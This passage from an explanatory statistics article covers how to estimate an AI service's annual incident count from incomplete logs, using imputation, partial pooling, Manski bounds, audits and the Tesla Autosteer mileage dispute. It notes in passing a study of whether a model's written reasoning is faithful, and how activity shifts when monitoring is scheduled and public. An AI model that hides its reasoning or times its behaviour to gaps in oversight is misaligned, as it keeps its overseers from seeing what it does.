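T is the total variance and M is the number of completed data sets, here 5. W, the within-imputation variance, is the average of the variances that each result would have if its data set were real and complete. B, the between-imputation variance, measures how much the results differ from each other. It is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by M − 1. The extra B/M accounts for using a finite number of imputations. The textbook chapter *Why and when multiple imputation works* explains that confidence intervals would be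 too short without it.

For the annual count, W is zero because each completed data set has an incident total for all 100 million conversations, which leaves no sampling error. *Pooling multiple imputations when the sample happens to be the population* (Vink and van Buuren, 2014) tested this case with a simulated population of 1,000. With 10% of values missing, the ordinary rules gave intervals about twice as wide as necessary, while setting W to zero gave intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, as they should.

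In the example, B is (15² + 7² + 1² + 6² + 15²)/4 = 134. The total variance is 1.2 × 134 = 160.8, so the standard error is about 12.7, close to the 12.8 from the direct calculation.

If the company wants to estimate the expected number instead of the annual count, W rises from zero to about 80, the Poisson variance of a complete year's count. The standard error becomes √(80 + 160.8), or 15.5, and a direct calculation gives 15.6.

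Five imputations can illustrate the method but are too few for a published estimate. With W at zero, the interval uses a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval wider when M is small. Five imputations give a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and a range of 45 to 115. Fifty would typically give a range of about 54 to 106. *Why and when multiple imputation works* reports that researchers traditionally used three to ten imputations, but that current advice is to use more, such as 50.

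If the company skipped the first step and drew the unseen incidents from the estimated rates of 0.2 and 1.4 every time, its range would be too narrow, because it would be treating a rate estimated from 21 incidents as exact. The totals would still average about 80, but the only variation left would be Poisson variation around an expected 50 unseen incidents. The standard error would fall to √50, or about 7, and the range would shrink to 66 to 94. *Using Multiple Imputation of Latent Classes to construct population census tables* avoids the same mistake by re-estimating its model on bootstrap samples before imputing.

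Asking a language model to guess the missing data can cause a similar problem. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's repeated answers may vary too little to reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. The resulting intervals are likely to be too narrow. A company that had a model guess which unrecorded conversations contained incidents would face this problem even if the guesses were right on average.

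Rubin's rules also require the imputation and the analysis to use compatible assumptions. Otherwise, according to *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026), the rules can overestimate or underestimate the variance. An incompatible imputation can also distort the estimate itself. Suppose the company imputes agent incidents from one shared rate and then uses the completed data to compare the older and newer models. Five-sixths of the newer model's conversations are unrecorded, so most of its incidents would be imputed from the shared rate, and the two models would look more alike than they are.

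### Partial pooling for strata with few or no incidents

Small strata cause trouble for all of these calculations. Suppose the company divides its agent conversations by the customer's industry:

| Industry | Conversations (millions) | Recorded (millions) | Recorded incidents | Rate from own data | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Retail | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
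| Banking | 17 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| Health care | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Using each industry's own rate gives 53 agent incidents a year instead of 70. Most of the drop comes from health care, where the estimate is zero incidents in 13 million unrecorded conversations. But if the true rate in health care were 1.4 per million, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no incidents in the 2 million recorded conversations. The standard-error formula also gives zero when the estimated rate is zero, so the health care rate appears to be known exactly, even though health care has the least data.

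The company could use a rate of 1.4 for every industry, which is *complete pooling*. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between this and estimating each industry's rate separately. It uses *partial pooling*, which treats the industries' true rates as draws from a common distribution, so that each industry's data help to estimate the others' rates. Gelman and Little (1997) combined partial pooling with post-stratification for surveys, estimating many small groups together and then weighting them by their true size.

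In a simple version, the incidents in each industry follow a Poisson distribution and the industries' rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. The estimated rate for an industry with x incidents in n million recorded conversations is

(x + a) / (n + b)

The table uses a = 7 and b = 5, which has the same effect as adding 5 million recorded conversations with seven incidents to each industry's data. Health care has so little data of its own that its rate rises from 0 to 1.0 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.9. Software's rate falls only from 1.67 to 1.55. The estimate for all agents becomes 66, or 76 for the whole service.

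A full analysis would estimate a and b from how much the industries' rates differ, but four industries provide little information about that. With the average rate held at 1.4, setting b to 1 would give health care 0.47 incidents per million, and setting it to 20 would give 1.27. The company should publish the estimate along with how much it depends on b. It also has little reason to abandon the two-product estimate of 80, because if all four industries had the same rate, differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance about a third of the time.

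Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one stratum to have a higher rate than another. If health-care agents handle prescriptions while other agents write marketing emails, pulling the health-care rate towards the average is a mistake. The analyst can include known differences in the model, or pool only strata that are alike. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) suggests grouping ship compartments whose coatings wear out in similar ways, since any one compartment often has little defect data.

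The choice of pooling can change an estimate greatly when some people have far more events than others. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) studies young psychiatric inpatients with autism and estimates how many further episodes each aggressive episode directly triggers. The estimate was 0.90 with complete pooling and 0.74 with partial pooling, which gave patients with frequent episodes less influence. Triggered episodes can trigger others, so the expected number of later episodes is about 8.9 with complete pooling and 2.9 with partial pooling. A few customers with many incidents could distort an AI company's pooled rate in the same way.

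### Evidence from AI data

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied these methods to incident logs from a deployed AI system. Pan and colleagues write that no repository of field data yet records AI failures together with exposure and operating conditions.

Researchers use these methods in AI testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses inverse probability weights to correct for testers choosing some tasks more often than others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the reliabilities of related kinds of task follow a common distribution, then combines them in a weighted sum. In both cases, the testers can choose what to observe, unlike a company whose customers have turned off logging.

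The research closest to incident monitoring is on user ratings. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) started with 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality, and counted 62.5% of them as good. They grouped the answers by topic, simulated users who rated only some of them, and tried to recover that percentage from the simulated ratings.

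When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, ratings were missing at random within topics. Weighting reduced the error from 2.5 percentage points for the raw average to 0.2, and a basic partial-pooling model reduced it to 0.8. The researchers then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating. The raw average was off by 36 points, and the error was still 25 points with weighting and 26 with partial pooling. The 95% interval from partial pooling was typically only about 6 points wide and never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

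Standard measures of model fit did not reveal the failure. The basic model predicted held-out ratings about as well as a model that came within 8 points of the truth, because both fitted the ratings that users had left. Cross-validation is the usual way to compare such models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, used it to choose between analysing participants' results on five tasks independently and partially pooling them. It helps with that choice, but it can't show whether a company's unrecorded conversations differ from its recorded ones.

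Morandi and Viswanathan dropped the 49% of answers that the clustering program could not assign to a topic. An incident estimate should keep such conversations, perhaps in a separate stratum, because unusual requests may be among the riskiest.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment where correction raised the estimated share of good answers from 34% to 83%. Their source is a technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% seems to be the output of the correction, not an independent measurement. The example shows how much a correction can change an estimate, but it is weak evidence that the corrected figure is right.

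Weighting can leave most of the bias in place even when the weights are well behaved. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Keeping only the problems that the model solved correctly biases the result, so the study weighted each of those problems by the inverse of its chance of being solved, given its number of steps. No weight exceeded 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472. Yet weighting removed only 23% of the bias, giving an estimate of 56.4% when the rate measured directly on all problems was 50.7%. Using a separate probability for each group of problems instead of a smooth curve raised the share of bias removed to 34%. The number of steps evidently did not capture all the relevant differences between solved and unsolved problems.

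### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Typical failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification | Total use, recorded use and incidents for each stratum | Strata are too coarse to remove the bias, or too small for stable rates | The estimate moves when the analyst splits the strata further; some strata have few or no incidents |
| Inverse probability weighting | Characteristics that predict coverage, for recorded and unrecorded use | A few incidents have very large weights, or the coverage model omits something important | The effective sample size is far below the number of incidents; one incident changes the total noticeably |
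| Multiple imputation | Characteristics that predict incidents, and a model of how they do so | The analyst treats estimated rates as exact, or the imputation conflicts with the later analysis | The range is much narrower than a direct calculation gives; a new set of random draws changes the result |
| Partial pooling | The same as stratification, plus a judgement about which strata are alike | The model pulls an unusual stratum too far towards the average | The result depends heavily on the assumed spread between strata |

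A company with a few strata, each containing many recorded uses, needs only stratification and the direct standard error. This method is also the easiest for an outsider to check, since the whole calculation fits in a small table. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that if the estimate keeps changing as the strata become finer, recording probably still depends on something that varies within the coarser groups.

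The more complicated methods are worth the effort when the data are messier. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, note that imputation generally uses the data more efficiently than weighting but requires a model of all the missing values, whereas weighting requires only a model of which cases are complete. If much of the data is missing, a poor model can seriously bias estimates from either method. The paper also describes a combined method that imputes isolated missing values and uses weights for larger missing blocks. An AI company could use it if some of its logs lack only the model version while other conversations have no log at all.

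## Bounding the rate when unrecorded use may be different

Stratification, weighting, imputation and partial pooling all give the wrong answer if unrecorded conversations are riskier or safer than recorded ones of the same kind. A company that can't rule this out can still calculate how low and how high the annual incident count could be. The width of that range depends on how much the company assumes about the unrecorded conversations.

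### Assuming nothing about the missing conversations

The economist Charles Manski proposed the most cautious calculation in 1989. The analyst gets the lowest possible count by assuming that no unrecorded conversation contained an incident, and the highest by assuming that every one did. The invented service has 30 known incidents and 40 million unrecorded conversations, so its annual count lies between 30 and 40,000,030 if each conversation counts as at most one incident.

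The lower of these *worst-case bounds* is worth publishing, because nobody who accepts the 30 known incidents can argue that fewer occurred. The upper bound is useless here because the distance between the bounds always equals the unrecorded share of use, in this case 40 percentage points, whatever the company is measuring. That distance can be tolerable for common outcomes. If users were satisfied with half of the recorded conversations, they were satisfied with between 30% and 70% of all conversations. But a 40-point range is far too wide for an incident rate below one per million. To bring the upper bound down to 100 incidents, the company could leave only 70 of its 100 million conversations unrecorded.

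More data of the same kind would neither narrow these bounds nor remove the error in the simple estimate. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem rather than statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists faced a more extreme version of this problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that without further assumptions, the possible infection rate spanned more than 99 percentage points. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was easy to defend because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. This assumption, combined with a range for the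 accuracy of negative tests, lowered the upper bound for Illinois to 51.7%.

For the invented service, the equivalent assumption is that the rate ratio k is at most 1. The upper limit then falls from 40 million to 80, the estimate when k equals 1, while the lower limit stays at 30. The company can defend this assumption if, for example, it keeps conversations because a classifier flagged them. If users turn telemetry off before trying something dangerous, k is above 1, so 80 becomes the lower limit and the upper limit is still in the millions. For customers with zero data retention, it is unclear whether k is above or below 1.

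Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether such bounds are worth calculating. Manski recounts that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Manski responds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He recommends starting from weak assumptions and then adding stronger ones, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range. He also thinks that "missing at random" is rarely a credible assumption for passively observed data, which includes most company logs.

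Cochran's complaint is fair for the upper bound when the event is rare. A regulator who is told that the figure is between 30 and 40,000,000 learns something useful only from the lower bound. But a reader who sees only the estimate of 80 can't tell how much it depends on the assumption that k is 1.

### Writing the count in terms of k

The company can show this dependence with one formula. If k were 1, the unrecorded conversations would add 50 incidents to the 30 known ones, one in the consumer app and 49 in the agent service. With a rate ratio of k in both products, the estimated annual count is

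30 + 50k

| k | Annual count | Share of agent incidents that the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 46% |
| 1 | 80 | 30% |
| 1.4 | 100 | 23% |
| 2 | 130 | 18% |
| 5 | 280 | 8% |

The last column can help in judging k. The logs cover 30% of agent conversations, so k = 2 means they contain only 18% of agent incidents. Someone who knows how the logging works may find it easier to judge whether 18% is plausible than to judge a ratio of two rates.

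Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used nearly the same quantity for COVID-19. His κ (kappa) is the odds that an infected person got tested, divided by the odds that an uninfected person did. Replacing "tested" with "recorded" and "infected" with "contained an incident" makes κ almost exactly 1/k for rare events. His method takes a user-supplied range for κ and returns a range for the infection rate. Assuming that testing strongly favoured infected people makes the resulting range much narrower, but, he writes, "at the cost of reduced credibility".

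Stoye also showed that the bounds depend on which unknown quantity the analyst chooses to limit. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with negative tests were infected anyway, so their upper bound on the infection rate could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, a range he could take from medical research, and this lowered the upper bounds considerably. Manski and Molinari's range for the share of infected Italians who died ran from 0.1% to 8.6%, whereas Stoye's range for mid-April 2020 excluded a fatality rate as low as influenza's, which some people were publicly suggesting at the time.

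A company can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that unrecorded use contained at most 50 incidents, which caps the estimate before the company has looked at any logs. A limit on k is safer because the estimate still rises and falls with the rate in recorded use.

The two products can have different values of k. With k_c for the consumer app and k_a for the agents, the incident count is 30 + k_c + 49k_a. Even if unrecorded consumer conversations were ten times as risky as recorded ones, the total would be only nine incidents higher than if they had the same risk. The company can therefore concentrate on the agent service when it looks for evidence about k.

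### Tipping points

A regulator often needs to know only whether a rate is above or below some limit. In a *tipping-point analysis*, the analyst finds the value of k at which the conclusion would change. If the limit is 100 incidents a year, then 30 + 50k = 100 and k = 1.4. (This is unrelated to the agents' rate of 1.4 per million.) The company meets the limit if unrecorded conversations are up to 40% riskier than recorded ones, and exceeds it if they are any riskier.

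With a limit of 300 incidents, the tipping point would be 5.4, and the company could defend its conclusion against most doubts about the missing data. With a limit of 60, it would be 0.6, and the company would have to show that unrecorded use is much safer than recorded use. A tipping point of 1.4 is low enough to be a concern because the customers who gave up zero retention had a ratio of about 2, although they had too few incidents for a reliable estimate.

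Chance also affects the tipping point, since the company estimated the agents' rate from 21 incidents. The count reaches 100 at k = 2.2 if the true rate in recorded use is at the lower end of its 95% interval (0.87 per million), and at k = 0.9 if it is at the upper end (2.1 per million). An analyst can combine this uncertainty with the uncertainty about k by giving k a probability distribution, but readers can use a tipping point without one by comparing it with their own view of k.

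Comparisons between a company's own models need the same treatment, because k cancels out only if the logs cover the same share of each model's conversations. The older and newer agent models had the same recorded rate, but the logs cover 50% of the older model's conversations and 17% of the newer one's. If k is 2 for both, the older model's true rate is 2.1 per million and the newer model's is 2.6, or about 22% higher.

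### Defending a range for k

To publish a range for the annual count, the company has to choose a lowest and a highest plausible k. One way to make that choice less arbitrary is to divide the unrecorded use by the reason it is missing and give each part its own range. Suppose the 35 million unrecorded agent conversations divide like this:

| Why there is no record | Conversations (millions) | Plausible k | Incidents |
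|---|---|---|---|
| Customer runs the agent on private servers | 20 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 21 to 42 |
| Customer has zero data retention | 10 | 0.5 to 2 | 7 to 28 |
| User turned telemetry off for this task | 5 | 1 to 10 | 7 to 70 |
| All unrecorded agent use | 35 | 0.7 to 2.9 | 35 to 140 |

The last column multiplies the number of conversations by 1.4 per million and by k. Adding the 21 recorded agent incidents and 10 for the consumer app (assuming k = 1) gives 66 to 171 incidents a year. The range is wide because the company knows little about unrecorded use. Tasks for which a user turned telemetry off make up a seventh of the unrecorded agent conversations but account for 63 of the 105 incidents between the two ends of the range. Finding out why users turn it off would therefore narrow the range more than studying the private servers would.

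The recorded data give a rough guide to which values of k are plausible. If the agents' incident rate differs by a factor of two between customers with many tools and customers with few, then an unknown difference between recorded and unrecorded customers could also be that large. For k to be 10, the two groups would have to differ in something far more closely related to risk than anything the company measures. Customers turning off telemetry just before dangerous tasks could create such a difference, but a server setting that an administrator chose two years ago probably wouldn't.

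All of these ranges are judgements, so a company that wants to stay below 100 incidents can choose 0.5 to 1.3 and find reasons afterwards. Manski calls this practice of choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". Manski and Molinari also criticise ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which researchers try several strong assumptions and compare the results, because often none of the assumptions is realistic. For example, recalculating the count with k at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would look careful, but none of the results would be right if the true value is 3.

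The objection is correct, but it also applies to the single estimate of 80, which depends on the judgement that k is exactly 1. With a published range, readers can at least see the judgement. The company can make the range harder to abuse by having someone with no stake in the result set it before anyone calculates the count, and by giving a reason for each end. It should also publish the formula and the tipping point, so that a reader who thinks k = 3 is plausible can calculate the resulting 180 incidents themselves.

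### Replacing the judgement with an audit

Manski writes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the choice between strong conclusions and credible ones, though not remove it. For incident logs, the most direct improvement is an *audit sample*. The company selects unrecorded conversations at random, gets permission to examine them or has the customer examine them, and counts the incidents. Dividing the incident rate in the sample by the rate in recorded use gives an estimate of k.

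The difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose the true rate in unrecorded use is p per conversation and the auditors examine n independent conversations. The probability that they find no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the auditors find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

3/n

This is the *rule of three*. The limit of 3.7 expected incidents for the voice agent was higher because it came from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit. The auditors would need about 2.1 million conversations (3/0.0000014) without an incident to exclude a rate of 1.4 per million and so show that unrecorded agent use is safer than recorded use. At one minute per conversation, that is about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Excluding the tipping point of k = 1.4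 would take about 1.5 million conversations without an incident.

A clean result from a smaller audit can be weak evidence that the rate is low. If auditors examine 10,000 unrecorded conversations and find no incidents, the rate could still be 300 per million, which corresponds to a k of more than 200.

Even if unrecorded use were safer than recorded use, the large audit would often fail to show it. If the true rate were 0.7 per million, half the recorded rate, the auditors would expect 1.5 incidents in 2.1 million conversations and would have only a 22% chance of finding none. Finding one incident raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to 6.3/n. A company planning an audit should choose a sample large enough to give a useful upper limit even if the audit finds a few incidents.

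The auditors can review fewer conversations if they sample only those in which an incident was possible. For example, an agent can delete the wrong file only if it has permission to delete files. Suppose the company knows from account settings that the agent had this permission in a tenth of its unrecorded conversations. The auditors then need to sample about 214,000 conversations, a tenth as many as before. Software can also screen the sample first and pass suspicious conversations to human reviewers, though the rule of three then applies only to incidents that the software can detect.

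The company could also audit a more common event that often precedes an incident. Suppose agents stray harmlessly from their instructions once in every thousand recorded conversations. In a random sample of 20,000 unrecorded conversations, the auditors would expect 20 such lapses if k were 1. If they found 40, the estimate of k would be 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.7. That result would be much more informative than finding no serious incidents in the same sample, but using it requires the company to assume that serious incidents have roughly the same k as harmless lapses. The assumption seems reasonable if both come from the same confusion in the model, but much less so if the serious incidents come from deliberate misuse.

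Audits can also have missing data, because customers who refused logging may refuse an audit too. Suppose those who agree account for 21 million of the 35 million unrecorded agent conversations, and the auditors find the same rate there as in recorded use. If the company treats that rate as exact and sets k to 1 for the consumer app, the annual count becomes 60 + 20k, where k now refers only to the customers who refused. The tipping point rises from 1.4 to 2.0. The company must still make a judgement about k, but the audit has more than halved the number of incidents that depend on it.

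The rule of three also assumes that the conversations are independent. Two million conversations from five large customers could all be free of incidents because those five happen to have good safeguards. A sample spread over many customers is more informative. Sampling from weeks that have already passed also helps, because customers who know about an audit in advance may behave more carefully.

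### Unassigned mileage and Tesla's Autosteer

The hypothetical company knows how much of its use went unrecorded but not how many incidents occurred in that use. In a well-known road safety case, investigators had crash counts but lacked much of the exposure data.

In January 2017, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation opened after a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), crash rates fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA calculated the rates before and after installation by dividing the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the number of miles driven. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, not just those driven on Autopilot. NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or the mileage.

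Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company, requested the figures in February 2017, sued for them, and received them in November 2018. It published its findings in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, a 39% fall from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

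Tesla's mileage data were incomplete. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after it. For some cars the two readings were identical, so the mileage at installation was clear. Other cars had a gap between the readings, and many cars lacked one or both readings.

| Mileage data | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
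|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between the readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA treated the missing miles as zero. In the third and fourth groups, it counted 18 airbag deployments but no miles before Autosteer, which raised the "before" rate. Leaving out both groups shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 11%, even with the gap miles in the second group still ignored. For the full data set, about 41 million additional miles before installation would have erased the fall.

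In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. This figure made headlines, but it is uncertain. The group contains 13% of the cars, and the reason their records are complete is unknown. If deployments follow the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the increase is 4% to 143%.

Quality Control Systems Corp. had its own doubts about the data for these cars. Its regression model gave an even larger increase, with the odds of an airbag deployment 2.4 times as high after Autosteer, but the same model implied that cars became less likely to crash the more miles they drove. The company suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that crashed cars drove less because they were in the repair shop. It also pointed out that the data excluded cars scrapped before they could receive Autopilot, and that some of the early miles came before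 Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking. Some crashes may also be missing, a weakness that NHTSA found in Tesla's crash telemetry in 2024. Quality Control Systems Corp. declined to judge whether the data were trustworthy. Niedermeyer (2019) harshly criticized the regulator in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* but agreed that the result for the complete group was hardly definitive.

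The 8,881 cars with a mileage gap show how little the data could establish. Their owners drove about 58.5 million miles between the two readings, 2.6 times the mileage that NHTSA counted before installation. Some of those miles came before Autosteer and some after, and nobody outside Tesla could tell how many. The analyst can calculate both extremes and the values between them:

| Share of gap miles driven before installation | Deployments per million miles before | Deployments per million miles after | Change |
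|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 0.37 | −77% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | −30% |
| 71% | 0.56 | 0.56 | none |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.71 | +60% |

These are also worst-case bounds, but they are narrow enough to be useful because total mileage is known, unlike the number of unseen incidents. Still, they include both a large fall and a large rise in the rate. Autosteer looks beneficial if less than 71% of the gap miles came before installation and harmful if more than 71% did. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gap miles were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, and inferred that NHTSA had seriously undercounted the earlier mileage. That is a good reason to distrust the first row of the table, but it doesn't show whether the true share is above or below 71%.

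Adding the cars with complete mileage moves the tipping point to about 47%. If half of the gap miles came before installation, the two groups together had 0.72 deployments per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 after, which is practically no change. Pooling the groups is questionable because one shows a rise and the other probably shows a fall, but the result is far from a 40% reduction.

In May 2018, before the data came out, NHTSA began to distance itself from the claim, calling its analysis a "cursory comparison" and saying that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). When Quality Control Systems Corp. published its report in February 2019, NHTSA said it was reviewing the report and would comment as appropriate (Insurance Journal, 2019). It does not appear to have published a fuller reply. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies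 automated driving, told the same outlet that an overworked agency had done "a back of the envelope calculation" that became more important than anyone intended.

In a statement printed in Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*, Tesla objected that the analysis had dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that the data now represented about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven. It also cited its own newer figures from roughly two billion miles, in which drivers using Autopilot had fewer accidents than those who weren't.

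The first objection gives some reason to doubt the 59% rise, since the cars with complete mileage data may be unusual. It doesn't support the 40% fall, which depends on the cars whose mileage is missing. The newer figures cover billions more miles, but they compare miles on Autopilot with other miles, so they can't show how to classify the 58.5 million. Those two kinds of driving also took place on different roads, because Tesla intended Autosteer only for highways, according to NHTSA's report.

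A small audit might have shown what share of the gap miles was driven before Autosteer was installed. If Tesla or the cars' owners could have established the mileage at installation for a few hundred randomly chosen cars, from service records or software logs, they would have known that share to within several percentage points. A few hundred would have been enough because every car would have provided information, whereas an auditor looking for one incident in a million conversations learns almost nothing from each one.

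## Gaps in time, with bursts of AI use and repeating cycles compared

Logs can be complete for most of the year and empty for the rest, for example every night or during one fortnight. Analysts usually scale up the count, so if monitoring worked for half the year, they double the number of incidents. This gives the right answer on average if incidents were as frequent while monitoring was off as while it was on. When use follows a daily cycle, the company can check this by monitoring a few of the missing hours on a later day. If the gap falls during a sudden burst of use, such as the weeks after a new model's launch, there may be no similar period to monitor later.

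### The error from scaling up recorded time

Let λ(t) be the *incident intensity*, the expected number of incidents per week at time t. Let m(t) be 1 when monitoring works and 0 when it doesn't, and let T be the length of the year in weeks. E[ ] is the average over the whole year.

The true expected total is T·E[λ]. On average the logs contain T·E[mλ] incidents, and monitoring worked for a share E[m] of the time, so scaling up gives T·E[mλ]/E[m]. Subtracting the true total leaves

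error = T·(E[mλ] − E[m]·E[λ]) / E[m] = T·Cov(m, λ) / E[m]

The covariance, Cov(m, λ), is positive if monitoring tends to work when incidents are frequent, negative if it tends to fail then, and zero if the two are unrelated. A company that monitors one randomly chosen hour in ten therefore has no error on average, although its estimate will be imprecise. The error can be large if a company monitors all year except the fortnight when incidents are most frequent.

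Intensity is the product of two things, the amount of use per week, v(t), and the number of incidents per unit of use, r(t). The error splits the same way:

error = r_rec × (scaled-up use − true use) + use during the gaps × (r_rec − r_gap)

r_rec is the incident rate in recorded use, and r_gap is the rate during the gaps. The term with scaled-up use is the *volume error*, caused by people using the system more or less than usual while monitoring was off. The other term is the *risk error*, caused by conversations being more or less dangerous than usual during that time.

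A company that knows from its billing records how much use took place during the gaps can scale up its recorded incident count by use instead of by time. This removes the volume error completely but does not reduce the risk error. In the notation of the earlier bounds, r_gap is k × r_rec, and knowing the volume does not help determine k.

### Gaps in a repeating cycle

Suppose an AI service has an average of one minor failure an hour, with a daily cycle of

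λ = 1 + 0.5 × cos(2πt/24)

where t is the number of hours since the daily peak. The intensity is 1.5 per hour at the peak and 0.5 twelve hours later. If the company monitors only the half-day around the peak, it sees an average of 1 + 0.5 × 2/π = 1.32 failures an hour. Scaling up to the full day overstates the total by 32%, and a longer record doesn't help, because every day has the same gap.

Watching a few nights helps because each night is like the others. The unwatched half of the day averages 0.68 failures per hour, so ten nights would yield about 82 failures. Averaging that rate with the 1.32 per hour from the watched half gives the correct rate of 1, and chance in the ten nights adds a standard error of only about 4%. If incidents averaged one a day instead of one an hour, the company would need 240 nights for the same precision.

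If the amount of use follows the cycle but each conversation is equally risky at all hours, the company doesn't have to monitor any nights, as long as it counts the conversations.

Ecologists have dealt with night-time gaps for decades. They use instruments on towers to measure the flow of carbon dioxide between a forest and the air. The method needs turbulent air, and nights are often still, so researchers discard many night readings. Forests absorb carbon dioxide in daylight and release it at night, so scaling up the daytime readings would greatly exaggerate how much carbon they store. *Gap Filling Strategies for Defensible Annual Sums of Net Ecosystem Exchange* (Falge et al., 2001) reports average data coverage of about 65% of the year.

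A common way to fill a missing half-hour is to use the average for the same half-hour on nearby days. Falge and colleagues compared this with a regression on conditions such as light and temperature. The annual totals differed by −45 to +200 grams of carbon per square metre, which is a lot for a forest that absorbs a few hundred. Moffat and colleagues (2007) later found smaller effects when they cut artificial gaps into records from six European forest sites and tried 15 ways of filling them. Most methods changed the annual total by no more than 25 grams either way, but gaps of several days were harder to fill than short ones.

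A well-designed monitoring schedule can still give biased results, as air-pollution monitoring in the United States shows. Many monitors run only every sixth day. This schedule covers all seven weekdays every 42 days, so the weekly traffic cycle does not bias the results, whereas a monitor that ran every seventh day would always measure the same weekday. But the schedule is public. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found about 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

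Because five days in six are unmonitored, a 1.6% difference between monitored and unmonitored days makes the annual average about 1.3% too low. The error is small, but it comes from people reacting to the monitoring, so averaging over more years would not remove it. Choosing the monitored days at random and keeping them secret would remove it.

### A burst that happens once

Now suppose a different service has one incident a week for 50 weeks and 20 a week in the two weeks after it launches a new model, when use is ten times the usual level. The table's unit of use is the amount in an ordinary week, so each of those two weeks counts as ten.

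| | Weeks | Use (in ordinary weeks) | Incidents | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Launch fortnight | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Whole year | 52 | 70 | 90 | 1.3 |

If the company loses only the logs from the launch fortnight, it has records of 50 incidents in 50 weeks. Scaling up to 52 weeks gives an estimate of 52 incidents, but the true number is 90. Monitoring worked for 96% of the year but covered only 50/70, or 71%, of use.

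Suppose the company learns from its bills that use during the launch fortnight was ten times the usual level. It can then multiply the recorded rate of one incident per unit of use by 70 units, which raises the estimate to 70 incidents. The estimate still misses 20 incidents, which are the risk error, because each conversation in that fortnight was twice as likely to go wrong. This was perhaps because the new model had faults that nobody had fixed yet or because many people were trying unfamiliar features. The company can't determine this higher risk from its bills or from the other 50 weeks of data.

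The ecologists' method fails here too. It fills the fortnight with the average for the same hours in the neighbouring weeks, which gives one incident a week and 52 for the year, the same total a simpler method would give.

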